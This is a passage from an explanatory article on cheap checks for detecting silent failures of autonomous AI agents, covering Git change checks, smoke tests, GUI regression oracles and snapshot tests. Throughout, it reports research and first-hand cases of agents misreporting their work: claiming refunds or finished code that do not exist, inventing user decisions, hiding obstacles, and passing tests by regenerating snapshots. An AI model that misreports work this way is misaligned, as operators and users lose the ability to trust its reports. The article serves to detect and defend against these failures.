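# Cheap change-detection checks for silent failures of autonomous agents

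## What a silent failure is and what a cheap check can show

An autonomous agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a database or a web browser. People often leave agents to run overnight or on a schedule, then rely on automatic signals to learn how the run went, such as the program ending without an error, a green status light, or a final message from the agent saying the job is done. All of these signals can be present when the job is not done. In a simulated airline help desk, for example, an agent told a customer in writing that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database had no record of this.

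*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes this case and measures how common the pattern is in 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. A grading program compared the final state of each simulated system with the state the task called for, and 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of those, about 6% of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not do the task or passed the customer to a human, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for set phrases such as "successfully" or "unable". This method is crude, but it agreed with a hand check of 200 messages in 91.5% of cases.

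A *silent failure* is one in which the work is missing or wrong while every automatic signal indicates success. The 616 runs count because, outside a benchmark, no grading program would show that the message was wrong. The 753 runs don't count because the agent itself reported a problem. Older writing on reliable computing uses the term differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a silent failure as one in which a system delivers nothing at all. The airline case would be an "unsignaled failure" in its terms.

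Deciding whether a run really succeeded requires an *oracle*, software testers' term since 1978 for whatever decides whether an observed result is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey possible oracles, including a formal specification, an earlier version of the same program and, as a last resort, a person who looks at the output. *Full verification* checks the result against everything the task required, by a thorough test suite, expert review or proof. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* with ThinkingBox, a test environment they built around 507 business workflows. When a customer asks for a refund on part of an order, its checks test whether the order is in the right state, the refund exists, and the agent left every other customer and item alone. The run passes only if all the conditions hold.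 Somebody has to write those conditions for each task, including which changes must not happen.

A *cheap check* is an automatic test that takes little effort to write and little compute to run, and that tests for one coarse sign, such as whether an output file exists. A *change check* is a cheap check that compares the state before and after a run to detect only whether, or roughly how much, it changed. At the airline, a change check would compare the reservations database before and after the conversation. It would have flagged the $686 refund without any refund-specific rules, provided that the agent had written nothing else to the database.

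### How the signals stay healthy while the user suffers

Cloud engineers ran into this problem before agents existed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, argued from experience with production cloud systems that major breakdowns come more often from subtle faults that leave a component apparently running than from a clean stop. In their model, an observer monitors the system for faults, and a reactor restarts or replaces parts when the observer finds one. The applications that use the system also gather their own evidence about its health, for instance from slow replies. A system is in *gray failure* when at least one application finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch *differential observability*.

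Huang and colleagues give an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which virtual machines had severe network trouble. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, small regular messages that confirm that a machine is alive. A helper program on the physical host collected them from the virtual machine by a local call, which did not cross the failed network. The heartbeats therefore kept arriving, and recovery began only when a user complained.

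The heartbeat correctly showed that the machine was alive, but it did not measure what Azure's customers experienced. Huang and colleagues considered measuring that impractical in a cloud with many tenants, because the provider cannot track how every application uses the system. They recommended using several measures of health instead of a single heartbeat, and observing the system from many vantage points.

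The operator of an agent is in much the same position. The person who set the task corresponds to the application, and the scheduler or dashboard corresponds to the observer. ConnectOnion's *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work* (2026), a small first-hand account, describes four agent jobs that ran in sequence overnight. The first job reached its step limit and printed "Task incomplete", but it exited with code zero, which by convention means success. The scheduler acted on the code, marked the job green and launched the other three, which relied on work that had not been done.

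Anthropic warns users that a green status on a routine, an agent job that Claude Code runs on a schedule, means only that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error. H Company's developer guide, *handling failures*, likewise warns that a session can reach the status "completed" without having done what the user asked. The guide points developers to a separate field that holds the agent's own assessment of the outcome. That field helps when an agent reports its own failure. It doesn't help with the airline agent, whose own assessment was the false signal, or with the agent system in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which turned error messages into plausible reports.

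Advani's data suggests that a second, independent view of the state may help with agents too. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could alter the records, and nearly half of the failures were silent. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could verify the state independently, and 3% of failures were silent. Because telecom was the only group of tasks with this arrangement and had only 15 silent failures, Advani reports the difference without claiming a cause.

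### What a change proves

If a task requires changing something, such as a file, a booking, or the weights of a neural network, a run that leaves everything unchanged has failed. A check that finds no change therefore establishes failure. Finding a change is only weak evidence of success, because the agent may have changed the wrong record or changed the right one incorrectly.

How little a passed change check shows depends on what agents do when they fail. Li and colleagues report that many failed runs in their business workflows ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the records. A change check would pass all of those. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to see what the agents would do. One faulty read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true total was 48,750.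 A change check would pass this run too, because the agent gave an answer, and the number was believable. Another cheap check, comparing the number of rows the agent received with the number in the table, would have caught the error, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

Barr and colleagues write *G* for the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and *D* for the oracle actually in use. For a run *a*, *G(a)* means that the run is correct and *D(a)* means that it passes.

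- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. Every correct run passes, so there are no false alarms. A check for a necessary sign has this property.
- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*. Only correct runs pass, so no failure slips through. This takes a sufficient sign.

Barr and colleagues add that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. An example in their survey can be used to show how far apart the two can be. A program that computes *e^x* must satisfy *e^a* × *e^−a* = 1, so a tester can multiply its results for 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product is 1, without knowing what either result should be. A condition like this, which must hold in every correct run whatever the input, is an *invariant*. It is a good check, but a program that returned 1 for every input would pass it.

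Other tasks, such as tidying code, must preserve behaviour, so a necessary sign of success is that the program's output did *not* change. Regression testing reruns old tests on a new version, using the previous version as the oracle for whatever behaviour the new one should keep. If the new version also adds a feature, the old oracle doesn't cover it, and somebody must extend the oracle.

Unchanged output is not sufficient either, because the tests may miss the inputs on which the two versions differ, and an agent that never touched the code would also pass. A run that ends normally and reports success but changes nothing is a *no-op run*. A tidying task therefore needs one check that the source files changed, to rule out a no-op run, and another that the program's output did not, to detect changes in behavior.

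All this assumes that the sign accompanies every success, which is often only nearly true. Some of Li and colleagues' tasks require the agent to refuse an ineligible request, so an unchanged order can be the correct result and an alarm about it would be false. A check can also miss failures because it covers too much. If the agent's own log file is in the folder being compared, the folder changes on every run, and the change check becomes a *vacuous check*, one that always passes because it tests nothing.

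Cheap checks look for three kinds of sign. The simplest is that something exists or has changed, such as a file, a database row or a set of weights. The second is that something runs or renders. A *smoke test* checks that a program starts and its main functions run, and a similar test can check that a web page draws something on the screen. Barr and colleagues class crash detection as an implicit oracle, because a crash is wrong for almost any program and can be recognised without a specification. The third is a shift in a measured distribution, such as the frequency spectrum of a sound, or the error rate of a few machines that receive a new version before the rest (a *canary release*). Healthy measurements also vary, so someone has to choose how large a difference counts, and lowering that threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

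### Counting catches and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a check works. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that it flags. For example, if 50 of 1,000 runs fail silently, a check with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 30 of the failures and about 48 of the 950 healthy runs.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
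|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Healthy runs | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All runs | 77.5 | 922.5 | 1,000 |

The check raises about 78 alarms, of which 30 are real, so an operator who looks into every alarm will find nothing wrong about three times in five. Of the roughly 922 runs that pass, 20 are failures, or about 2.2%, down from 5% before the check. Whether the check is worth using depends on how much work an inspection takes and how much harm a missed failure does.

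In general, if a share *p* of runs fail silently, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

- the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*);
- the share of failures among passing runs is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The first formula implies that as agents improve and fail silently less often, a smaller share of a check's alarms are real. If 10 of every 1,000 runs fail silently instead of 50, the same check raises about 56 alarms, and only 6 are real. If 200 fail silently, it raises 160 alarms, and 120 are real. Although the check is identical, an operator would probably switch it off in the first case and praise it in the second.

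Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. On the original 1,000 runs, the check is right about 932 times, while a check that passes every run would be right 950 times even though it catches no failures.

The detection rate also depends on how the agent fails. If 30 of the 50 silent failures are no-op runs and in the other 20 the agent changed the wrong thing, a change check catches exactly the 30, and no adjustment to the check will catch the rest. For an agent that always writes *something*, the same check's detection rate could be near zero.

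The numbers in the example are invented, but Advani measured similar rates for a small statistical classifier that scores each run by the words in its transcript, in about a millisecond. With the threshold set to flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the silent failures. Half of its flags were false, so it flagged roughly 5% of the healthy runs. A stricter threshold, which flagged 5% of runs, caught 51% of the silent failures, and 28% of the flags were false. A looser one, which flagged 20% of runs, caught 89%, but more than two in three flags were false.

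Setting up the classifier took work, however, because it had to learn from runs that somebody had already sorted into successes and silent failures. It also learned vocabulary specific to one kind of work. Advani measured how well it ranked silent failures above successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple version scored 0.85 on new tasks from familiar kinds of work, but about 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 sorted examples of each class from the new setting, the score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

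## Coding agents that report finished work: did the files change?

Programmers usually keep their work in Git, a version-control system that records each saved set of edits as a *commit*. Commits sit on *branches*, separate lines of work that developers can later merge into the main one. A coding agent usually submits its work by pushing a branch to a host such as GitHub and opening a *pull request*, a proposal to merge that branch. Git therefore already stores the before and after versions that a change check needs, and anyone who checks can easily find a run that produced nothing.

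### A run that cost $5.84 and changed nothing

In *My AI Agent Spent $5.84 and Did Nothing*, Beni, a developer, describes such a run first-hand. Beni's system takes tasks from a queue and passes them to Claude's command-line program. Beni received a phone notification that task 19, a dashboard for mountain cameras, had completed in 14 minutes and 51 seconds at a cost of $5.84. When Beni followed the link to the pull request, GitHub showed that the new branch was identical to the main branch, because the agent had made no commits and changed no files.

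Task 19 repeated task 18, which had built the same dashboard on a different branch for $2.48. The command-line program had saved the earlier session, about 7.7 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and loaded it again. The agent mistook the earlier work for its own, used no tools, and reported that the dashboard was "fully built, verified, and pushed", which was true only of task 18's branch.

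Beni's system marked the task complete only because the program exited with code zero and its error field was false. It then pushed the empty branch and tried to open a pull request, which failed because there was nothing to compare. That failure automatically revealed the problem, but the system had already recorded a success, and nothing acted on the failure.

This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how common such runs are. Beni also doesn't explain why the usage record lists 49,373 output tokens, far more than a short closing message needs, but the finding that the branch was empty doesn't depend on that figure.

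Beni stopped the program from resuming old sessions and added a step that saves edits the agent left uncommitted. The system now counts the commits on the new branch that aren't on the main branch, and if there are none, it marks the task as failed, whatever the agent reported. Beni doesn't say how many later runs this check marked as failed, or how many of those it marked wrongly.

### The check, step by step

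A somewhat more careful version of the same check works like this:

1. Before the run, make sure there are no uncommitted edits and record the current commit (`git rev-parse HEAD`). For a folder outside Git, compute a *hash* of every file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and save the list. Files with the same contents have the same hash, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one.
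2. Run the agent.
3. Count the commits made since the recorded one (`git rev-list --count START..HEAD`, where `START` is the recorded commit). Then list the files whose contents differ from it (`git diff --name-only START`), and add any new files that Git isn't tracking yet. Outside Git, compute the hashes again and compare the two lists.
4. If the task names an output, such as a report or a data file, confirm that it exists, that it isn't empty, and that it differs from any older copy.
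5. If no file differs, fail the run regardless of its exit code and closing message. If files differ but there is no new commit, save the edits before anything deletes them.

On most projects all this takes seconds. It is worth counting both commits and files, because each count alone goes wrong in some cases:

| What the agent did | New commits | Files that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Alarm |
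| Finished the work but forgot to commit it | 0 | Several | Pass, after saving the edits |
| Committed an edit, then reverted it | 2 | 0 | Alarm |
| Only caused a tool to regenerate a file | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Wrote a test but not the feature | 1 | 1 | Pass |

Beni's system starts its count from the main branch, which works for a fresh branch. But if a retry continues a branch that already has commits, the count is above zero even when the retry did nothing. Counting from the commit at which the run began avoids this.

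### Changes that mean nothing, and runs that should change nothing

Comparing hashes of files' contents is slower than comparing their modification times, but more reliable. A program that rewrites a file with identical contents still updates its modification time, and a restored backup may carry an old one. However, if a generated report includes the date and time of its creation, its hash changes on every run, so the check reports a change even when the rest of the report is the same. Removing the date line before computing the hash fixes this.

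An agent can also change dozens of files by only re-indenting the code, without doing any of the work. Git can ignore differences in spacing (`git diff -w`), but indentation is part of the program in Python, so this option can hide a real edit. A safer method is to run the same automatic formatter over the old and new versions and compare the results. If the task was to fix the formatting, this comparison would flag every correct run as unchanged, so the check has to vary with the task.

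An agent can complete a task correctly without changing any files, for example when somebody has already fixed the bug or when the problem it was asked to look for doesn't exist. Kawazoe, in *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, describes a workflow in which an agent that finds the work already done prints a special marker, and the workflow then accepts a run without commits.

The marker removes false alarms, but it makes the check depend on the agent's own report again. Beni's agent was sure that the dashboard was finished, so it would probably have printed the marker too. Kawazoe argues that later tests can still catch the missing work if the agent uses the marker wrongly. In Beni's case, the tests would have caught it only if they ran on the new branch, where there was no dashboard. An operator who uses the marker should send the run to those tests, or to a person, before counting it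 as done.

### The check on files named in a ticket

The two wrong passes at the bottom of the table are a reason for a stricter check. Kawazoe built one after an agent committed a test but not the code it was meant to test. The exit code was zero and the automated tests passed, and someone noticed the problem only because they glanced at the pull request before merging it.

The new check searched each ticket, the written description of a task, for anything that looked like a file name and failed the run if the agent hadn't changed every file named. Early on it caught a real failure, in which the ticket named `notion_sync.py` but the agent had written only a test for it. Kawazoe then spent about half a year patching the check before deleting it. The deletion removed 742 lines, including about 280 tests of the check, and added 39.

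The check missed half-finished work partly because it had to skip the roughly half of tickets that named no file. People tend to describe the result they want, such as a less sluggish reaction bar on mobile phones. If half-finished work was equally common in tickets with and without file names, the check could have detected at most about 50% of it.

False alarms did more damage. When a ticket asked for a change to one file and mentioned another as background, the check failed runs that correctly left the background file alone. Kawazoe set the check to ignore sections with headings such as "References" and "Notes", in English and Japanese, but colleagues kept inventing new headings. When the check had no list of changed files, it searched the agent's printed output for file names instead. The system cut long outputs at a fixed length, sometimes in the middle of a name, and correct runs then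 failed.

Kawazoe lost faith in the design after the check failed a run in which nothing had gone wrong. An agent looking into a ticket about the reaction bar found the work already done and printed the marker. While checking, it had run a command that installs packages, which regenerated `package-lock.json`, a file that lists exact package versions. The system automatically committed that file. The check then found a commit that didn't include the reaction bar's code and failed the run. To fix this, Kawazoe had to let the agent's own statement override the check, even though the check was meant to avoid relying on such statements.

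Apart from the ones due to cut-off output, these false alarms have the same cause. A mention in a ticket is a hint that a file needs changing, but it isn't a necessary sign of success. "At least one file changed" is much closer to one, at least for tasks that ask for new code. A hint can still be useful where failures are common. Suppose, though, that 50 of 1,000 runs are half-finished, and that the check catches 25 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the 950 healthy runs. It would then raise 120 alarms, of which 95 are false. (These numbers are invented. Kawazoe reports no rates.)

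Kawazoe now relies on commands written for each ticket, typically tests, that must succeed before the task counts as done. If they fail, their output goes back to the agent, which gets two more attempts. Kawazoe argues that this catches everything the file check caught and more, and advises against ever putting a check on the shape of the output before a check on behaviour. That seems right for the file check but goes too far as a general rule. The automated tests also passed in the original incident, so tests need to cover the missing work before they can replace other checks. And counting changed files doesn't require interpreting a ticket, so it avoids most of the patching that exhausted Kawazoe.

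### How often agents misstate their work

The best evidence on real use comes from *SWE-chat*, a dataset presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It contains about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, including more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 500 of these sessions at random and obtained 435 usable work reports. One author labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the record of the agent's earlier actions, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

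Many of these errors are not silent failures. In one case the agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10, but it had created the four new ones as asked. Researchers using a much stricter measure had a language model judge 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and their own work, and found severe overselling in 1.8%. A misleading claim counted as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was blatant, such as an invented test result. A second model tried to refute each severe case before it was counted. The gap between 37% and 1.8% is therefore mostly due to different definitions, and the share of sessions with missing or wrong work that the agent reported as done probably lies between the two figures.

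A change check would miss the worst example from that study. An agent had to interview its user and write down the user's decisions for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent made up the decisions, wrote them into a file and committed it.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235 of them (69%), the agent overstated what the work achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. Only 13 (4%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. These are the closest to no-op runs, but in at least one of them the agent had changed files. Checking only whether files changed would therefore probably have caught few of the 339 cases. However, the sample over-represents sessions in which a developer was present and noticed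 something, and no-op runs may be more common when nobody is watching. None of these studies counts no-op runs separately.

Another simple check, comparing the version the report describes with the version in place, would catch some of the errors that a change check misses. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request was unchanged. In another, the agent reported a fix as live and healthy while the server was still running the previous version. Every commit has a unique identifier, so a script could compare the identifier of the agent's commit with that of the commit in the pull request or on the server.

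The same idea applies to tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build, improve or edit other agents, documents six unsupported final reports in the building tasks. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that a file worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Saving a hash of the file at each test run and comparing those hashes with the delivered file's hash would reveal the mismatch.

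Catching such errors early saves some work. Yang and colleagues found that resolving a false claim after a user challenged it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull the average up. The researchers also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's record. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones, compared with 60% and 4% when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The detector does far better on such errors than a change check could, but it requires a strong language model to read the full record of every run.

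Checking whether files changed can't verify a task that consists only of reading, because reading leaves the files as they were. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. These runs were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted. A simple check is to compare the list of files the agent opened with the list it was supposed to read. This detects files the agent never opened, but it can't show whether the agent properly reviewed the files it did open.

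An agent's admission of failure seems much more trustworthy than its claim of success. In the building and improving tasks of *AgentSWE*, 21 final reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. Operators can therefore probably accept admissions of failure without checking them and focus their checks on claims of success.

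In a set of browser experiments, one developer ran two fairly small models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on each of four simple tasks. A program then tested each page against a success condition that the agent had not seen. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success. No agent reported failure in any run. The rates of silent failure varied widely. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, but on a task that involved deleting items, Mistral Small failed silently in 12 of 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b in 2 of 20.

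In 34 of 89 runs, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, logged in, correctly noted that the "Logout" link meant the login had worked, then clicked the link, which logged it out, and reported success. Comparing the login link before and after the run would have caught this failure, because logging out restores the original link. The developer at first described the failure as a general property of browser agents, but withdrew the claim after two more tasks designed to reproduce it produced no silent failures in ten runs.

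Agents sometimes report failure. When the developer cut off the session halfway through the login, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Many of the failed runs in Advani's study ended with the agent admitting failure or handing over to a human. The browser results come from one person's tests on models well behind the current best, so they are weak evidence about newer agents.

Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. One headline described the increase for GPT-6.2 Astra as a doubling, but *What GPT-6.2 Astra's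 hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) points out that the headline doesn't give a baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, in which case the rates in ordinary use could be higher than in the tests.

This kind of omission is hard to find by checking the report's claims, since they may all be true. If the obstacle is a missing input file, a script can look for the file before the run starts and stop if it isn't there, which also avoids a wasted run.

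## Nightly smoke tests of desktop programs

A smoke test is a quick first check of whether a program still works after a change, which counting changed files can't show. The name comes from hardware testing, where an engineer switches on a new circuit board and looks for smoke.

By the 1990s, Microsoft and some other software companies ran smoke tests every day. *Daily Build and Smoke Test* (McConnell, 1996) describes the process. Each day, the team combined all the source files into a runnable program, called a *build*, and then ran a short end-to-end test on it. Windows NT 3.0 had 5.6 million lines of code in 40,000 files, and a complete build took up to 19 hours on several machines. Its team still built it every day and credited much of the project's success to the daily builds.

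McConnell asks only that the test expose major problems and that a passing build be stable enough to test more thoroughly. Daily testing also makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because if the program worked on day 17 and fails on day 18, a change made in between broke it.

Game studios use smoke tests for the same purpose today. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that some studios produce several internal builds a day and update hundreds of quests a week. Smoke tests give designers an early sign of whether players can complete a new quest, and later tests look for other bugs.

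### Replaying thousands of clicks overnight

In the early 2000s most teams left the graphical interface (the windows, menus and buttons) out of their smoke tests, although it could make up half of a program's code. Tools existed that recorded a tester's clicks and replayed them, but somebody had to record each test by hand, and many tests broke when the layout changed. Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan (2003), in *DART*, automated the process:

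1. DART opens every window of the current version and lists the controls, such as buttons and text boxes, with their properties.
2. It works out which actions can follow which, and generates short tests from them.
3. It runs the tests and stores the state of the interface as the expected result.
4. At night, after developers have changed the program, it runs the tests on the new version and compares the results with the stored ones.
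5. In the morning the developers receive a report of the differences by e-mail.

The stored state is a set of triples (*control*, *property*, *value*), for example (Button1, Caption, "Cancel"). A test fails if the program crashes, if a triple differs from the stored one, or if an action in the test no longer exists. DART is therefore a form of regression testing that uses the previous version as the oracle.

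Memon and Xie (2005), in *Studying the Fault-Detection Effectiveness of GUI Test Cases for Rapidly Evolving Software*, measured how well this works on an office suite of five Java programs written by undergraduates at the University of Maryland: a word processor, a spreadsheet, a paint program, a calculator and a presentation tool. DART generated between 5,000 and 11,000 tests for each program, nearly 38,000 in all. Most tests consisted of two actions, such as "New" followed by "Undo", and none had more than three, not counting the clicks needed to open menus. A test took about five seconds, so one machine would need roughly 7 hours for 5,000 tests and 15 hours for 11,000.

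Graduate students then made 200 copies of each program and seeded exactly one fault in each copy. They used twelve types of mistake that developers had reported in an earlier version of the suite, such as a wrong comparison sign, an inverted condition or a call to a similar but wrong function. DART ran every test on every copy.

### How much of the screen to compare

Memon and Xie compared five oracles, which differ in how much of the interface they cover and how often they check it:

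| Oracle | What it compares with the stored version | When |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The control just used | After every action |
| L2 | All controls in the active window | After every action |
| L3 | All controls in all visible windows | After every action |
| L4 | All controls in all windows, including invisible ones | After every action |
| L5 | The same as L4 | Only after the last action |

L1 caught the fewest faults. L2 did much better, and L3, L4 and L5 did equally well. L1 can miss a fault that stops "Paste" from inserting text, for example, because it compares only the menu item, which may look normal even when the document is wrong.

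Memon and Xie also tested whether running more tests could make up for a narrow oracle. For each program, they drew 200 random sets of each of four sizes (100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tests). On the presentation tool, which they chose as a typical case, 2,000 tests with L1 did much worse than 100 tests with L2. At five seconds a test, the 2,000 tests take nearly three hours and the 100 tests take a little over eight minutes. Larger sets caught more faults with every oracle, but the gains slowed between 1,000 and 2,000 tests.

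For sets of the same size, L2, L3, L4 and L5 caught similar numbers of faults. L2 and L5 took much less time than L3 and L4, and L5 needed only a quarter to a third of the storage of L4. Memon and Xie therefore recommend running many tests with L2 or L5 as the oracle.

Longer tests didn't make up for a narrow oracle either. In three of the five programs, single-action tests with a detailed oracle caught more faults than two-action tests with L1. *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?* (Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan, 2003) describes an earlier experiment whose results also favored detailed oracles. It compared 11 oracles on four programs, using 600 tests and 100 faulty versions of each. The more detailed oracles needed fewer tests to catch a large number of faults, although each test required more resources.

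What a check covers can therefore matter more than how often it runs. Comparing only the file that a coding agent was asked to edit is a bit like using L1. Comparing the whole project folder takes little more effort and also reveals damage elsewhere. L2 and L4 gave similar results, however, so widening the check adds little beyond a certain point.

The good result for L5 may not carry over to agents. Each test had at most three actions, so any change a fault made to the interface was probably still there at the end. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a comparison at the end can miss something the agent broke and later restored. It also does little to help find the step that went wrong.

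### Faults that no number of tests would catch

The tests caught many faults in four of the programs but did poorly on the spreadsheet. Its developers had written a custom control for the cells, and DART by default recorded only the standard Java types, so the stored state left out the cells' contents, style and font. A formula could display a wrong number in thousands of tests without any of the five oracles detecting it.

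DART missed every fault of one of the twelve types, a wrong operator in calculations on individual bits. These faults changed the font style of text, which DART didn't record either. The comparison can't detect such faults, however often it runs. Detecting them requires recording the missing property, which for the spreadsheet meant writing an oracle specifically for its cells.

Memon and Xie found these gaps because they had planted the faults and knew what the tests should have caught. An operator can do the same on a small scale by changing one value in a correct output and seeing whether the check raises an alarm.

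DART ignored the position, width and height of controls because the operating system opened windows in a different place each time. It also ignored a log window that displayed the current time and memory use. Checking these would have raised an alarm on every run, but ignoring them meant that DART might miss a fault that shrank a button until it was unreadable.

Other code went unchecked because the tests never ran it. Each program had between 44 and 106 exception handlers, code that runs when an error occurs, which together made up about 5–10% of the code. No test caused an error, so no handler ran. DART also sent actions straight to the program without using the mouse or keyboard, so the code for a right-click, for example, never ran. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Fault-detection Effectiveness of Smoke Regression Test Cases* (2004), an earlier study of four of the programs, Memon and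 Xie attributed 40% of the code that never ran to missing mouse and keyboard events and 30% to errors that never occurred.

Silent failures can start in error handling, as they did when Wu's agent system turned error messages into plausible reports, so it deserves more attention than its share of the code suggests. A smoke test that includes one deliberate error, such as a missing input file, would run some of this code with little extra work.

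The experiment probably makes the tests look better than they would be in practice. Memon and Xie placed faults only in code that between 20% and 80% of the tests ran, which was 30–40% of each program. Students could not plant faults in the exception handlers, so the number of faults caught doesn't measure how well the tests detect mistakes there. This restriction is also hard to reconcile with Memon and Xie's explanation for some of the remaining misses, that the tests never reached the faulty code.

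The programs also suited the method. They were student work, and nearly all of their code served the interface, so a mistake was likely to show on the screen. Memon and Xie expect different results for programs with complex calculations behind a simple interface. A payroll system, for example, may write a wrong amount straight to a database without showing it in any window.

### Changes that developers meant to make

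Each faulty copy differed from the original only by its seeded fault, so the experiment measured detection but not false alarms. On a real project, developers change the interface on purpose, and DART flags those changes too. Memon and Xie acknowledge this but don't say how often it happened. Finding the cause of a reported bug took them one to two minutes. That is quick for a handful of reports, but renaming one button in the main window could make thousands of tests fail.

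When a change is intended, the developer has DART store the new state as the expected result. If the developer overlooks a bug introduced with the change, the bug becomes part of the expected result, and DART will pass it every night from then on.

Web developers now use much the same method under the name *snapshot testing*. The first time a snapshot test runs, it stores the program's output, such as the structure of a web page, and later runs compare the new output with it. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, seeded small faults automatically in 51 open-source JavaScript projects and ran the projects' own tests:

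| Tests run | Median share of all seeded faults caught | Median share caught in code the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot tests only | 22.2% | 52.2% |
| Other tests only | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| Both | 36.5% | 68.4% |

The differences between snapshot tests and other tests are not statistically significant. This is a good result for a check that a developer can write in one line without working out what the output should be. The two kinds of test also caught largely different faults, so snapshots can catch faults that a project's existing tests miss. Still, about half of the faults in code that the snapshot tests ran didn't show up in a snapshot.

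Fujita and colleagues also surveyed 60 developers who had experience with snapshot testing. Thirteen complained about false alarms, and 17 complained that long lists of differences were difficult to review. These answers may not represent developers in general, since only about 5% of the people invited gave a usable response. But a developer who faces a long list of mostly harmless differences will be tempted to accept them all, which takes a single command.

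Snapshot tests have another weakness when an agent writes the code. If the stored snapshot is missing, the testing tool Jest stores a new one without comparing anything. An agent can make a failing test pass by deleting or regenerating the snapshot, even without meaning to cheat. The file comparison from the previous section lists any snapshot files the agent touched, so a person can look at those first.

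### When there is no earlier version

A program that an agent has just written has no earlier version to compare with. Traditional tools that click at random can still test it, but they detect only crashes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do better in *GUITAR-Bench*. They seeded 95 faults in 20 web applications, all of which still started and displayed normally. Each agent received a running application, a general instruction to find defects and a limit of 300 actions, but no description of correct behaviour.

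The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5, reached a screen where the fault could be triggered for 94.7% of the faults, but it reported only 72.6% of the faults. The same model with simpler software around it reported 42.1%, and the other models reported between 6.3% and 27.4%. The agents' false alarm rates are harder to establish because the applications may contain real bugs that nobody planted.

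Some agents saw evidence of a fault but didn't recognise it. One application for converting numbers to Roman numerals turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420. An agent tried 421, noted that the converter "works normally" and moved on. Comparing the output with a stored correct result would have caught the error without any knowledge of Roman numerals. Wang and colleagues used such a comparison to verify their seeded faults, by replaying the same steps on a clean copy and a faulty copy and having a language model compare the screens.

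The hardest faults to find became visible only after the agent had left the screen where it triggered them. There were only eight, and Claude Code found four of them, compared with about three quarters of the other faults. DART's short tests would probably miss many such faults too, even with a stored version to compare against, because a test of two or three actions often ends before the affected screen opens.

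## Web pages and audio: did it render, did the spectrum change?

Coding agents often build web applications, which usually combine browser pages with a server that stores data. Counting changed files shows only that the agent wrote something, so a script has to start the application and open it in a browser to check whether it works. Playwright, a free tool, lets a script open pages, click buttons, read text and take screenshots.

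Such a script can make five checks, each more demanding than the one before:

| Check | What it newly catches |
|---|---|
| The server answers | The application doesn't build or start |
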